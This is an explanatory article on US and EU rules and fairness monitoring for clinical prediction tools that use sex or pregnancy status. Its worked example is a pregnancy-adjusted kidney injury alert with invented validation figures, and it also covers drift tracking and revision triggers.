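The provision on tools mentions sex but not pregnancy. However, another part of the same regulation defines sex discrimination to include discrimination based on "pregnancy or related conditions", so the first duty protects pregnant patients. It is less clear whether a pregnancy field "measures" sex, which would put the tool on the hospital's list under the second duty. OCR wrote that hospitals need not find every tool with an indirect measure, but should be careful with those they know about. Listing tools that use pregnancy status takes little work and avoids having to settle that question.

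### What a hospital has to justify

The rule does not forbid the use of sex. OCR explained when it published the rule that a hospital's efforts to reduce risk may consist of showing that an input is clinically indicated or follows evidence-based practice and does not result in discrimination. It gives age as an example of such an input. It calls race "highly suspect" and suggests that hospitals still using the race-adjusted kidney equation switch to the version without race.

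OCR doesn't say where sex falls between the two. The race-free kidney equation still includes sex, so OCR probably has no objection to a sex term with a physical reason behind it. The regulation also lets a hospital withhold a service it reasonably judges clinically inappropriate for a particular patient, as long as that judgment isn't a pretext for discrimination. Software that blocks ACE inhibitors in pregnancy should easily meet that standard.

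"Reasonable efforts" has no fixed meaning. When judging whether a hospital tried hard enough to identify its tools, OCR may consider:

- the hospital's size and resources
- whether staff use the tool as its developer intended
- whether the developer warned of possible discrimination, or the hospital found protected characteristics among the inputs
- whether the hospital has a process for evaluating its tools.

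A hospital does not have to obtain the training data. If it has reason to believe that a tool uses sex, it should check public sources or ask the developer. Certified health record software had to display information about predictive models, which OCR expected would help hospitals, but HHS has since ended that requirement. Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*, a law firm's summary written before the change became final, warned that hospitals would lose this information.

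The second duty can miss harmful tools because it requires hospitals to identify tools by their inputs. A creatinine alert that ignores pregnancy can miss kidney injuries in pregnant women, but it is not on the list because it uses no protected characteristic. Deleting sex from a model also takes the model off the list. The first duty still applies to both tools, but a hospital that checks only the tools on its list will not notice the harm.

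### Court rulings and rule changes in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, struck down parts of the regulation to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. The affected provisions, listed in HHS's Federal Register notice (2026), do not include the provision on decision tools or the clause on pregnancy. According to the notice, everything else remains in force. OCR will no longer investigate complaints based on gender identity under the struck-down provisions. The online text of the regulation still lists gender identity and so does not reflect the ruling.

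The federal agenda published in July 2026 lists a planned proposal on Section 1557 but does not include its text. In *Trump administration releases the long overdue 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026), the Center for Reproductive Rights expects the proposal to amend the wording on sex discrimination, which could affect the pregnancy clause.

HHS has also stopped using disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). Title VI covers race, colour and national origin, so the change does not directly affect sex. If HHS did the same for sex, the first duty would have much less effect, because few hospitals choose a model in order to harm women.

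### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is closer to product safety law than to civil rights law, and most of its duties fall on the company that supplies the system. The Act classes an AI medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale, as with most diagnostic software. It also classes emergency triage systems as high-risk.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. They must examine the data for biases that could harm health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Other articles require them to document accuracy for specific groups and to monitor the system after sale.

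The Act does not forbid using sex or pregnancy status or require a separate justification for either, but the supplier must show that the data and results suit the intended patients. This makes the Act stricter about omissions than the American rule. If a company sells a kidney alert for all adults but trained it on almost no pregnant patients, the gap in the data is a problem whichever inputs the model uses. Pregnancy status is health data, which EU privacy law protects more strongly than recorded sex, so suppliers need a firmer legal basis for collecting it.

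None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

### What published models report

Hospitals will often find little evidence about fairness in the research literature. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 widely cited papers from leading journals, 23 on cardiovascular disease and 22 on COVID-19. None evaluated a fairness metric, such as a gap in sensitivity between groups. By the review's counts, up to 41 used sex in modelling, eight of them by building separate models for women and men.

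Some of the papers in the review did compare AUCs between groups, but they seldom discussed what a difference meant for patients. The review covered only two diseases.

Researchers who study fairness tend to neglect calibration. A larger review by Liu and colleagues covered 272 papers on fairness in medical AI. Sex or gender was the most studied characteristic, examined in 153 papers. Only nine of the 272 papers assessed calibration.

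The number of available measures is part of the difficulty. In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) found 63 fairness metrics in 42 papers. Only 19 were designed for health care, and only one, the subgroup net benefit described earlier, measured whether decisions benefited patients. Few had been tested properly in clinical settings, and studies rarely gave confidence intervals. The count excludes counterfactual fairness and other causal measures.

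Matos and colleagues advise against equalised odds because it combines two kinds of error into one figure that is hard to interpret. They recommend comparing AUCs between groups, although an AUC does not account for the threshold at which clinicians act. They also consider subgroup net benefit particularly relevant, though it needs more testing. It is the better choice for a model that guides treatment.

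Under TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 checklist for papers on prediction models, researchers should describe known health inequalities, explain any steps they took on fairness, and report performance with confidence intervals for key subgroups. The checklist does not specify which subgroups or measures to use, so a paper on a kidney model could follow it without mentioning pregnancy. Matos and colleagues say that TRIPOD+AI and two other guidelines, FUTURE-AI and STANDING Together, treat fairness "with caution and minimal specificity".

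### A model record for pregnancy status

Since neither the law nor the guidelines prescribe a format, a hospital can write its own short record for each sensitive variable. The example below is for an alert that compares creatinine with the limits for the patient's stage of pregnancy. The limits come from Skinner and colleagues, and the results are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Meaning | Pregnant, with the week; recently pregnant (a birth or loss in the past six weeks); not pregnant; or unknown |
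| Source | Antenatal record, laboratory pregnancy test or a clinician's answer to a prompt, each with its date. Diagnosis codes are too slow and too broad |
| Reason for use | Pregnancy raises filtration, so the upper limit for creatinine falls from 90 µmol/L to 67, 63 and 66 in the three trimesters. A kidney specialist and an obstetrician approved the limits |
| Measured gain | Tested on 5,000 past pregnancies with 100 kidney injuries. Without pregnancy status: 40 injuries found, 19 false alerts. With it: 75 found, 304 false alerts |
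| Subgroup results | Injuries found: 9 of 15 in the first trimester, 20 of 25 in the second, 46 of 60 in the third |
| Unknown values | Never treated as "not pregnant". If creatinine is between 64 and 90 and the patient could be pregnant, the software asks the clinician and offers a test |
| Review date | June 2027, or earlier if a trigger occurs |

The gain depends on how many false alerts the hospital will accept for each injury found. If it accepts 19, the 285 extra false alerts cancel out 15 of the 35 extra injuries found, leaving a net gain of 20 per 5,000 pregnancies, or 4 per 1,000. A hospital that accepts only five should not use these limits, because the extra false alerts would outweigh the extra injuries found.

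The record should also include how the hospital decided which patients had kidney injury, because the standard criteria are unreliable in pregnancy. In this example, two specialists read the notes of all 5,000 patients. That is a lot of work, so a smaller hospital may have to rely on another hospital's test.

The alert found 9 of 15 injuries in the first trimester, so its true sensitivity in that period could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 80%. The hospital therefore cannot say whether the alert works as well in early pregnancy as later.

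A record for sex in the same alert would need more detail under "Meaning", since many hospitals don't know what their sex field holds.

### Figures to track after release

All 272 papers in the review by Liu and colleagues used past data, so they provide little evidence of how fairness changes once a model is in use. Matos and colleagues warn of "fairness drift", in which the groups that benefited least at the start may be the first to lose out as a model ages. A hospital should track the following figures separately for women and men, and for pregnant and non-pregnant patients, even if the model does not use sex or pregnancy status.

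| Figure | What a change may mean |
|---|---|
| Share of patients with unknown pregnancy status | Staff are dismissing the prompt, or patients no longer want to answer |
| Share of patients flagged | The mix of patients or a laboratory method has changed |
| Observed outcomes compared with predicted risk | The model is out of date, or treatment is working |
| Sensitivity, false positive rate and net benefit at the threshold | Decisions have become better or worse |
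| Share of patients who had the diagnostic test | Doctors are looking for the disease more or less often, so the recorded outcomes are not comparable with earlier ones |

The third figure is easy to misread. Neher and Wolfson point out in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) that a sound model can seem to overestimate risk because doctors act on its predictions. Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 women and 1,000 men a 10% risk of a heart attack without treatment. Doctors then give all the men and half the women a drug that halves the risk. The men have 50 heart attacks and the women 75, although the model predicted 100 in each group.

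The hospital might then "correct" the predictions to 5% for men and 7.5% for women. If the treatment threshold is 8%, nobody gets the drug any more, and the next year each group has 100 heart attacks. The correction would also make men look healthier than women, although the only difference was that doctors had treated more of the men.

Neher and Wolfson deal with this by estimating what would have happened without treatment. They combine a model of the outcome with a model of who gets treated, and the estimate is sound if either model is right. The method needs some similar patients who went untreated. In the invented example every man got the drug, so the method could not estimate what would have happened to men without it. At a minimum, the hospital should record who received treatment.

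Their "unfairness tree" method can also find groups that nobody thought to check. It tests each patient characteristic to see whether the gap between predicted and observed risk varies with it. It then splits the patients on the characteristic with the strongest evidence, at the point where the difference is largest, and repeats the process within each resulting group. In six models that predicted death after a heart attack, the characteristics that consistently mattered were age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure.

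The tree is unlikely to find a problem that affects only pregnant patients because they are so few, so a hospital has to decide in advance to check them as a group. Neher and Wolfson warn that estimates for small groups can be unstable, and advise using separate data to check any group the tree finds.

### How few cases limit the checks

Suppose a hospital has 3,000 births a year and 2% of pregnancies involve kidney injury. It will see about 60 cases a year, or 15 a quarter. An alert with 75% sensitivity should find about 11 of those 15, but by chance it will find nine or fewer in roughly one of every seven quarters. If its true sensitivity dropped to 60%, it would find nine in a typical quarter, so one quarter's results are not enough to tell bad luck from a real decline.

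A full year works better. If the hospital investigates whenever the alert finds 39 or fewer of 60 cases, it will have a false alarm about one year in 20 and will notice a drop to 60% about four times in five. Because the alert could miss injured women throughout that year, specialists should read the notes of every missed case in pregnancy as it occurs. One case can reveal a faulty prompt or an out-of-date week of pregnancy long before the percentages do. Hospitals that use the same alert can also pool their figures.

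Women and men outside pregnancy usually provide enough cases for quarterly checks of common conditions. For rare ones, the same arithmetic applies.

### What should trigger a revision

The hospital should write down its triggers before release, when nobody yet has a result to defend. Matos and colleagues suggest judging a model by a minimum acceptable performance for every group, guided by clinical relevance, instead of aiming for equal figures at all costs. For the kidney alert, reasonable triggers would be:

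1. The alert finds 39 or fewer of the last 60 kidney injuries in pregnancy.
2. Specialists trace a missed injury to the way the software handled pregnancy status.
3. Predicted and observed risks differ by enough to change which patients get treatment, after allowing for treatment already given.
4. An input changes, for example because the laboratory adopts a new method, the hospital changes who may amend the sex field, or the share of unknown pregnancy status doubles.
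5. New research changes the size of the effect, as happened with female sex in the stroke score.
6. The law changes, for example through the planned proposal on Section 1557.

The first trigger needs a year of cases, but the second and fourth can occur in the first week. The hospital should also decide in advance what happens to pregnant patients while staff investigate. It could turn off the alert for them and send their creatinine results to the obstetric team, but only if that team has agreed to read them.
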